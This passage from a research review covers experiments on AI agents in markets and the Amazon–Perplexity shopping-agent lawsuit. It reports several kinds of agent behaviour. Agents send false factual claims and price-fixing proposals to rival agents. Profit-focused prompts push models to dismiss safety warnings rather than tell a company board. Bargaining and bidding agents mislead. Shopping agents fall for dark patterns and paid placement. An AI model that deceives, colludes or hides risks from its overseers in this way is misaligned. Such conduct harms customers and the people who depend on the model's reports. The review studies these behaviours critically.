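The e-mails were classified in three stages. First, a language model sorted each e-mail into a category, with the identities of the sending and receiving models hidden. The second stage extracted factual claims, such as a statement that the sender had already paid, and ordinary code compared them with the simulator's records. If a claim was materially false, the e-mail counted as misaligned even if the first stage had passed it. Finally, a language model checked a summary of the sender's reasoning for signs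 of intent.

By this method 12.6% of the e-mails were misaligned, and every simulated year contained some. About 65% of the misaligned e-mails were false factual claims and about 21% involved collusion. When Li and colleagues repeated the whole process with models from two other companies as judges, the overall misalignment rates were 11.5% and 10.4%.

It is unclear how many of the false claims were lies. Of the 218 misaligned e-mails with a reasoning summary, 33 had summaries that confirmed deliberate intent. Most of these 33 were proposals to collude, and none were among the 131 false factual claims. Many false claims were about past payments, which an agent could check in its bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at those records within the previous simulated day and still got the facts wrong, which could be poor bookkeeping. But the summaries leave out much of the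 reasoning, and they showed knowing misrepresentation in 69 other e-mails that had passed the first two stages.

An agent was more likely to send a misaligned e-mail if at least one of the last five it had received from the same agent was misaligned. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would turn a 12% chance into about 18%. The odds were also 1.58 times as high when stock was low, but this result was weaker when the other judges classified the e-mails. These are associations, so they don't prove that one agent's dishonesty causes another's.

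More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned e-mails, and they did not single out weaker models. Twelve of the models had also run a vending business without rivals. They made an average of $3,076 there and $1,447 in competition, as expected when several sellers share the same customers. Li and colleagues do not attribute the difference to misaligned e-mails, and they did not test whether the agents that sent them earned more.

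The study shows how existing models behave but does not show selection, because nobody retrained the models between simulated years or replaced the losers with copies of the winners. The e-mails also went to other businesses, not to the people buying drinks. Price-fixing would hurt those customers, but the agents that proposed it were trying to avoid competition rather than win it.

### Instructions to maximize profit

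A company's goals can affect what an agent reports even if the company never tells it to hide anything. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) had eight models act as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a company document with an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. Some prompts added that the assistant's main objective was to maximize profitability, and that it should neither escalate routine problems nor miss serious ones.

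In 3,600 trials, this addition raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. Models recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases, down from 74.4%, and rated the same warnings as less severe. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model hardly changed. In a small follow-up test, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned more before answering.

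In So's experiment, an instruction to put safety first changed almost nothing, which suggests that the models were not simply obeying. Yet even a mild instruction to use "sound business judgment" moved four of the models by 7.2 points towards dismissing the risk. Because the warnings were ambiguous, some of the more relaxed judgments may have been reasonable. The experiment also had no rival companies. Competition would affect the models through their owner, who might stress profit more strongly when business is bad.

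### Deception that doesn't pay

Agents can be misleading and still lose. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a limit price, and in some trials one agent was given both limits while the other was given only its own. In one case, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a "fair price".

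A language model scored the agents' honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. The better-informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they usually misled without quite lying. According to game theory, their knowledge should have let them get most of the gain from trade, but they got the smaller share. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, sellers built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 29% of the available gain and buyers got 70%. The less informed agents tended to make ambitious offers, and the informed ones conceded.

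*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents bid for contracts and a language model playing the client chose a winner based on what they said. Most bids contained at least one falsehood, even when nobody had mentioned deception. Telling the agents they were allowed to deceive made false statements more frequent but hardly changed how often the agents won.

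Deception can also drive customers out of a market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes AI experts selling services whose quality the customer has to take on trust, as buyers of patent medicine did. In one version of the market, experts with no special instructions always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Most AI customers stayed away unless a rule made the experts liable for inadequate treatment.

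### "Moloch's Bargain"

Unlike these agents, the models in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) were trained on whether they won. "Moloch" is the writer Scott Alexander's name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. The study used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, all from real source texts.

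For each text, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas who chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the personas' comments. The trained models then competed against the originals on new texts. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content, and its verdicts matched human labels in 88 of 100 cases.

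The table shows the second version of the training. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of its contests against the original.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
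| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In their summary, El and Zou give relative changes, which sound much larger than the changes in percentage points. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing they report is the increase from 2.28% to 2.60% in the first row. With 1,024 products in the test, that is about three more misleading pitches, a difference that could easily be chance. They pair this rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales figure comes from the first version of the training, in which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

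The 188.6% rise in disinformation is the increase from 1.66% to 4.79% in the last row. It amounts to about 32 more false posts in 1,024, too many to put down to chance. But Llama's posts became more accurate over the same training and won more contests. In sales, the first version of the training raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% with almost no benefit to Qwen, whose share of contests won stayed at 50.1%.

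El and Zou did not compare how often false and accurate messages won, so the falsehoods may have been a side effect of something else that the audience liked, such as detail. A message with more specific claims has more chances to be wrong. For example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

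The simulated audience saw only the messages and never received the product, so it could not discover a false claim, complain or refuse to buy again. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of goods whose faults buyers never notice, but not of goods whose faults they discover, such as a watch case that turns out to be plastic. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might recognize fabrications and punish them. They had also told the models to stay truthful, but this did not prevent the increases.

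### Copying what wins

After Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained bargaining agents to maximize their financial gain, the agents made better deals and became less honest. When both sides received this training, the results favoured sellers, and the two sides together gained less than untrained agents had. The trained agents may have done better because they bargained harder, so the result doesn't prove that dishonesty increased their gains.

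Ying and colleagues let their bidding agents rewrite their own instructions after seeing how a session went. Even with no mention of deception, GPT-5's share of bids won rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models changed in the same direction. The agents may also have improved their bids in other ways.

Some agents were advised to favour honesty when they rewrote their instructions, and several of these also won often. But with two of the models, the agents advised to be honest made more false claims per session than agents given no advice. Ying and colleagues also tested the new instructions in nine unfamiliar scenarios. The Qwen agent won all nine after advice to deceive and six after advice to be honest. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a strategy that rare newcomers can't displace.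 Each agent revised its instructions only once, so the experiment can't establish that deception is stable in this sense.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) ran selection over more generations. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The researchers never told the agents how the market paid them or whether their answers were right.

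In one market, agents started with 1,000 units, earned 100 for any answer and paid 1 for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. At first they used about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with instructions to answer briefly lasted longer, so their instructions spread. By the end, one agent's instructions read "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right.

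In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. In another version, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random. Accuracy did not fall, so the rewording alone did not cause the collapse.

Customers in this experiment paid for every answer without checking it, much like buyers who can't judge a product. They ended up with worse answers even though no agent was deceiving them or trying to exploit them. An owner who keeps the profitable agents and drops the others could produce a similar result by accident. None of these experiments both let agents profit from lies and copied the winners over many generations, which would be the most direct test of whether competition leads to deception.

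### Are the simulations realistic?

A simulated agent may not behave as labelled. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) re-examined their own simulation of hotel bookings, in which they had tested two rules for AI sellers. One banned questions about a guest's budget or urgency, and the other stopped sellers from forcing extras such as breakfast into the basic price. The rules seemed to raise the combined gains of buyers and sellers for all three model sizes tested.

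But the sellers under the rules also used a more flexible format for their offers. When Zhu and Chang gave every seller the same format, the smallest model's gain fell from 87.4 units to 7.2, and the middle one's gain of 35.0 became a loss of 13.9. Results also varied a lot between repeated runs. For the largest model, the four buyers who had seemed to benefit most averaged 229 units in the first run and 37.6 over three new ones.

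Zhu and Chang also found that a prompt telling sellers to press harder for profit produced less profit (33.8 units) than an ordinary self-interested prompt (57.5 units). They tested this with only three buyers, so it is weak evidence about such prompts in general, but it does show that calling an agent a profit-maximizer doesn't guarantee that it maximizes profit. They recommend checking that agents respond to their supposed incentives, changing one thing at a time, repeating each run, and reporting both sides' gains.

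By these standards, the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues is one of the stronger ones because it ran each market ten times and included a version without selection. The vending study is weaker evidence about competition. Li and colleagues compared profits with and without rivals, but had no e-mails from agents that worked alongside one another without competing, so some of the 12.6% may reflect how these models write business e-mails under any conditions.

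#### Customers who say no

Simulated customers have faults as well. Chen (2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a match for an adult child, in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*. Payment records showed that 793 of the customers bought something. Chen gave a language model the first part of a conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one.

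The model imitated eventual buyers well but made the other customers too interested. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. The difference was greatest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest made it more resistant overall, but it then resisted too much when playing people who eventually bought.

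Experiments with simulated customers may therefore exaggerate how well pressure works. A company that trained its sales agent on such customers would get a pushier agent than its real customers reward. Chen did not vary the agent's tactics or check whether its statements were true, so the study can't show whether real customers reward deception. It also covers only one company in one country, and parents there may refuse in ways that are hard for a model to imitate.

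### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling agents to be honest does little when they are under pressure to win. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) told models to be honest and had them write product listings in competition with other sellers. The models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings.

A marketplace can't easily test every product, but it does receive complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation, and so its sales, according to the formula

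penalty = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

where *D* is the share of buyers who complain, *τ* allows for mistaken complaints, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The factor *λ* makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations, because buyers check their claims less carefully and each false claim therefore produces fewer complaints.

The simulation uses *τ* = 7.5% and *λ* = 3.6. An honest seller with a complaint rate of 6% pays nothing. A seller with a rate of 20% pays 0.35*c* if its reputation is 0.5, and 0.575*c* if its reputation is perfect.

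The penalty protected simulated buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. The agents themselves became much more honest when they also received a short note, each time their score fell, telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. Agents whose reputation couldn't fall kept inventing features. This is Klein and Leffler's argument about repeat business in a new setting, with the same weakness that buyers complain only about faults they notice. The note also has to come from the seller's side, and an owner who profits from false listings has little reason to add it.

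In the market for expert services, instructions to care about fairness or the total benefit to both sides mostly ended the fraud, but a seller would again have to choose to give those instructions. A liability rule that prevented inadequate treatment brought all the AI customers back without relying on the seller's goodwill. Outside a simulation, someone would have to prove that the treatment was inadequate, which is hardest for services that customers can't judge for themselves.

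## AI agents that buy on a user's behalf, 2025 to 2026

Sellers might earn less from hidden fees and long cancellation processes once AI agents do the shopping, because agents don't forget dates or tire of clicking. But agents also have weaknesses that sellers can learn to exploit, such as a tendency to choose from the first few products they see.

### Dark patterns designed for people

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents with 29 people on 55 real websites, mostly for shopping, food and travel. A browser extension added dark patterns to the pages, and 25 of the 29 people believed the websites had put them there. People avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time, and the agents' rates ranged from 62.4% to 68.3%.

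| Dark pattern | People's avoidance rate | Range for the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal button less prominent than acceptance | 100% | 95–100% |
| Fake evidence of popularity | 91% | 93–94% |
| Refusal worded to shame the customer | 85% | 83–97% |
| Advertisement disguised as part of the page | 60% | 45–84% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% |
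| Information hidden behind a link | 18% | 8–15% |

People and agents both resisted open pressure but missed things they had to look for. The last row is a strict test, because a participant who never opened a note about a fee failed even if the fee wouldn't have changed the purchase. The study included only 29 people, so it could have missed moderate differences between people and agents. The participants were young, well-educated and used to shopping online.

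Some of the agents worked only from screenshots, while others also read the page's code. The code helped agents find a faint button for closing a pop-up. But it sometimes separated a disguised advertisement from the small label identifying it, so the agent mistook the advertisement for a real checkout button.

In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), Ersoy, Lee and colleagues tested six agents on four websites they had built. When a site contained one dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. The two most susceptible agents, at 72% and 69%, were among the best at completing tasks. The two least susceptible, at 12% and 15%, usually avoided the dark patterns because they got stuck or never reached the checkout.

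Obstacles such as pop-ups worked especially well on the capable agents, even though software doesn't get tired or annoyed. These agents tended to clear them as fast as possible, even if that meant accepting an offer. One agent ignored a request for a political donation when it was the only dark pattern on the page, but clicked "donate now" when three other obstacles also appeared. Warnings helped only partly, and in a small test, agents with specific instructions on how to avoid a dark pattern still fell for it 43% of the time.

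### Steering an agent with true information

The models in those two studies are now old, but newer ones can also make mistakes. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and asked agents to buy products such as a light laptop with a long battery life. In each task, exactly one product met every requirement and was the best on every preference. The agents shopped on a neutral version of each site and on a version with eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, fees disclosed late in the purchase and preselected extras. None of the techniques involved a false statement about a product, and agents could find every relevant fact before they paid.

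| Test | Best product bought, neutral site | Best product bought, site with sales techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Five model families, about 70 products per task | 78.6% | 17.3% |
| The strongest of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with more reasoning, 2,112 products | 90.0% | 0% |

Sponsored placement did the most damage of any single technique. In one test, Li and colleagues moved a worse product into a sponsored slot near the top of the page. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they bought it in 48 of 60. In the largest shop, GPT-5.6 Sol looked at only the first of 88 pages of results in all 50 runs.

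When a user asked for two qualities without ranking them, GPT-5.6 Sol usually treated the first one mentioned as more important. Agents also often chose a product before they knew its full price. When the only technique in use was revealing a fee late, GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, bought the product with that fee in 35 of 60 runs.

In the smaller shop, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success on the site with sales techniques from 51.7% to 90%. Li and colleagues also built a defence in which the agent writes a fixed list of exactly what the user asked for before it starts browsing. Before buying, it can call a tool that makes it justify ending the search and check for missing facts. With this defence, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in the largest shop in 80% of runs, compared with 13.3% when the same advice was put in its instructions instead.

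In the smaller shop, the defence raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate from 11.7% to 66.7%, but the model took 2.6 times as long. The defence did little to help a small open model, which reached 4.2%, or 22.9% after further training.

These tests exaggerate the harm in some ways. They used all eight techniques at once, and they counted the second-best laptop as a failure even if its buyer would hardly have noticed the difference. They may also understate it, because the simulated sites didn't respond to the defence, as a real marketplace might. A real user would have trouble noticing the harm, because the agent brings back a decent laptop and the user never sees the better one on page 40.

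### An assistant that reveals full prices

A simpler tool, an automated assistant that points out when the same product is cheaper elsewhere and links to it, has done well with real buyers. Benjamin Lu, Daniel Markovits, Andrew Miller and Rory Van Loo gave 1,608 people $15 each to spend on gift cards in an online marketplace, and gave a randomly chosen group the assistant. Some sellers revealed mandatory fees only after a buyer had started a purchase, which raised the average price paid for identical cards by about 10% at most fee levels.

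The assistant reduced the number of overpayments by 63%. It also reduced the amount people overpaid so much that a seller would have earned more by showing the full price upfront. In the theory of hidden fees, a tool that only makes fees easier to avoid can help sellers keep hiding them, but this assistant informed people who would otherwise have overlooked the fees. The task was easy because gift cards of the same value are identical, whereas hotel rooms and insurance policies are much harder to compare.

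People who were shown fees late in a purchase trusted the marketplace less, even though the sellers had set the fees, and the assistant lowered their trust somewhat further. A marketplace might therefore want to police its sellers' fees, or to block the assistant that draws attention to them.

### What happens when sellers respond

Sellers who lose fee income can raise other prices. To study this, *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each rental cost the seller $80 a day, but the advertised rate was only about $70, and sellers relied on two fees to make up the difference. Renters were charged up to $15 if they returned a car short of fuel, which they could avoid only by driving to a pump. A preselected package of extras added up to $12, but an assistant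 could cancel it online before a deadline that appeared deep in the contract.

Half the renters received assistants. In one version of each market the sellers' terms were fixed, and in another the sellers could change their rates, fees and cancellation process. An assistant with permission to cancel the extras saved its user $13.70 a day when the terms were fixed and $8.70 when sellers could change them.

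Of the remaining saving, $5 came from lower bills and $3.70 from getting a car at all. Without assistants, these renters failed to finish a booking on about 15% of days and paid $120 for taxis. Sellers could win back money that renters saved on fees, but they had little effect on the saving from finished bookings.

#### People without assistants

As in the hotel example, customers who avoid a fee can push up the advertised price for those who still pay it. If assistants cancelled $10 of extras for half the renters, sellers that had only been breaking even would have to raise the daily rate by $5 for everyone.

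Huang and Xiao found no detectable extra cost for people without assistants. Across 30 simulated markets, these people paid an average of $0.38 more a day, with a 95% confidence interval from about $0.60 less to about $1.30 more. Sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40, recovering roughly half of their lost fee income, but they also reduced both fees, which helped people with and without assistants. The average is not a settled result, because it combines an increase of $1.71 in the first ten markets with a small decrease in the other twenty.

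The experiment's main limit is that its simulated renters read the fine print on 82.5% of days, whereas only 0.1% to 1% of real shoppers tracked by researchers opened a software licence. The simulated renters often didn't act on what they had read. Without an assistant, they cancelled the extras in time on only 36% of rentals, compared with 97% when an assistant could cancel for them and 93% when it could only advise.

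The simulated sellers behaved differently depending on whether renters read the terms. Nearly all of them earned a badge for listing their fees and not obstructing cancellation, which attracted renters who paid attention to it. When the renters were instead simple programs that never read the terms, about half of the shops obstructed cancellation. People without assistants then paid $5.60 more a day, although this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Real customers may be more like the renters that never read the terms.

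The results also depended on which model ran the sellers. Replacing it with one that followed its pricing software's advice almost eliminated the fees. Assistants then saved their users less, because there were almost no fees left to avoid.

Sellers could also resist effectively by accepting cancellations only by phone. Renters with assistants then cancelled in time in just 13% of cases. An agent that could make phone calls might do better, but a seller could then demand something else that only the customer can provide. Germany's cancellation-button law would prevent this for contracts that businesses sell online.

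### Exploiting agents without an agreement

A marketplace and its sellers can exploit the same buying agent without discussing it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a shopping site with six sellers of different quality. The site learned by trial and error how much weight to give sellers' payments when it ranked products. The sellers learned how much to pay and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to AI agents.

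The shopping agent was a formula that scored each product as

score = *αq* − *βp* + *B*

where *q* is quality, *p* is price, *α* and *β* are their weights, and *B* adds points for things that shouldn't matter, such as being first in the list. Affonso based these biases on tests of real models. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time.

The table shows the effect on consumer surplus, which here means the quality of the product bought minus its price.

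| Who learned to exploit the agent | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| The site only | −27.0% |
| The sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the two effects had simply added up, the loss would have been 17.4%. The sellers' tactics helped consumers when the site ranked products by quality. Better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions, so an agent swayed by these descriptions tended to choose good products. Once the site sold the top positions, sellers of poor products could buy the ones where a manipulative description worked best. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

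Competition law usually targets some kind of coordination, but here each side only did what raised its own profit. Neither had to know that the agent was biased. This is the same automatic optimization as before, applied to an AI agent instead of a human customer.

The agent's biases stayed constant, whereas a real agent's maker could try to correct them. Most of the harm came from the agent's preference for products near the top of the list, and shuffling the list before the model reads it might reduce that harm. But shuffling wouldn't help an agent that had loaded only the first of 88 pages. Affonso also argues that people are harder to exploit because they differ from one another, while a popular model makes the same mistake for millions of users. But a single correction to the model could also protect all of those users.

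### Keeping a record of past claims

An agent can ask several platforms for offers and remember which ones exaggerated. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated this with shopping requests based on Amazon reviews. A third of the platforms described their products in confident, one-sided terms without inventing features. These platforms won 73% to 78% of the top places in the agent's recommendations. When the agent kept a record of how earlier claims had compared with the user's experience, that figure fell to between 36% and 41%, close to their one-third share of the platforms. Users also became more likely to buy a product that suited them.

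*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines when such records make competition between platforms useful. In its model, a product's value to the user lies between 0 and 1, and a platform can claim more than the true value. If the agent keeps no records, a platform can't gain by claiming less than the maximum while its rivals claim the maximum. When every platform claims the maximum, the agent can only choose at random.

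An agent with records of each platform's past exaggeration subtracts the average from that platform's latest claim. Suppose one platform claims 0.95 and has overstated by 0.30 on average, while another claims 0.80 and has overstated by 0.05. Their corrected scores are 0.65 and 0.75, so the agent picks the second. This works even if platforms keep exaggerating, as long as each does so by a fairly steady amount.

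The difficulty is that a user learns the true value only of what she buys. If choosing between platforms by true value would improve each purchase by an average of *G*, and each platform's exaggeration never changes, then an agent that relies on its latest purchase from each of *n* platforms is sure to leave the user no worse off on average after

*n*/*G* purchases

With a gain of 0.1, the guarantee requires 100 purchases for ten platforms and 200 for twenty. Users may benefit much earlier. In one simulation under somewhat different conditions, they were ahead after 128 purchases, although the guarantee required 1,465. But even 128 is a lot for products people rarely buy, such as a sofa they replace every ten years.

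In the main simulation of 16 platforms, records turned users' average loss, compared with staying on one platform, into a gain of 0.048. About a third of users still did worse. In a second simulation based on Amazon products, Zheng and colleagues found no clear average gain, partly because the best product on other platforms was only slightly better than the best one already available to the user. Competition between platforms therefore helps most when they offer substantially different products to people who buy often. The model assumes that users learn exactly how good each purchase was, which they can't do when they must take a product's quality on trust.

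### Who pays the agent's maker

All these defences rely on the agent's maker wanting the user to get the best deal. A company that sells advertising or placement has a reason to favour sellers that pay it. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, one for $40 with a 5% commission to the agent's maker and the other for $38 with no commission. If the user buys the first on the agent's recommendation, the maker earns $2 and the user pays $2 more than necessary. The user would have to repeat the search to find out about the cheaper one.

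Like the site in Affonso's simulation, such a company would decide how much weight to give payments when it ranks products. It could also decide which platforms the agent asks and whether to keep records of their honesty. None of the experiments above tested an agent whose maker earned commissions, so they don't show how much commissions would change an agent's choices. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require such an agent to disclose the conflict of interest and ask the user before buying.

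Some companies own both the shop and the agent. Amazon, for example, has a shopping assistant, Rufus, which it says 250 million customers have used. An independent agent could act more in the buyer's interest, but only if the shop gives it access.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents* explains that the assistant sends screenshots of Amazon's pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and on a similar California law.

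According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had kept using those systems after Amazon told it to stop, and had sent private user data to its own servers. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended her order during the appeal.

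On 4 August, the appeals court set the order aside. Judge Smith wrote for the panel that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). The panel reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). It also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

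Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider a ruling that rejected its bid to block Perplexity, and called the company's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity concerned two laws and, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses, rested on the facts of that case. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the ruling in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. The panel sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling also doesn't require shops to make their sites work for agents. Guo and colleagues excluded some websites from their tests because a CAPTCHA, a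 puzzle meant to tell people from software, blocked the agents.

A shop can have honest reasons for blocking an agent, since customers' accounts contain addresses and payment details. It may also want to protect its advertising income, as Perplexity alleged. But if sponsored placement affects agents as strongly as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments, a marketplace might earn more by admitting them and selling top positions to its sellers.
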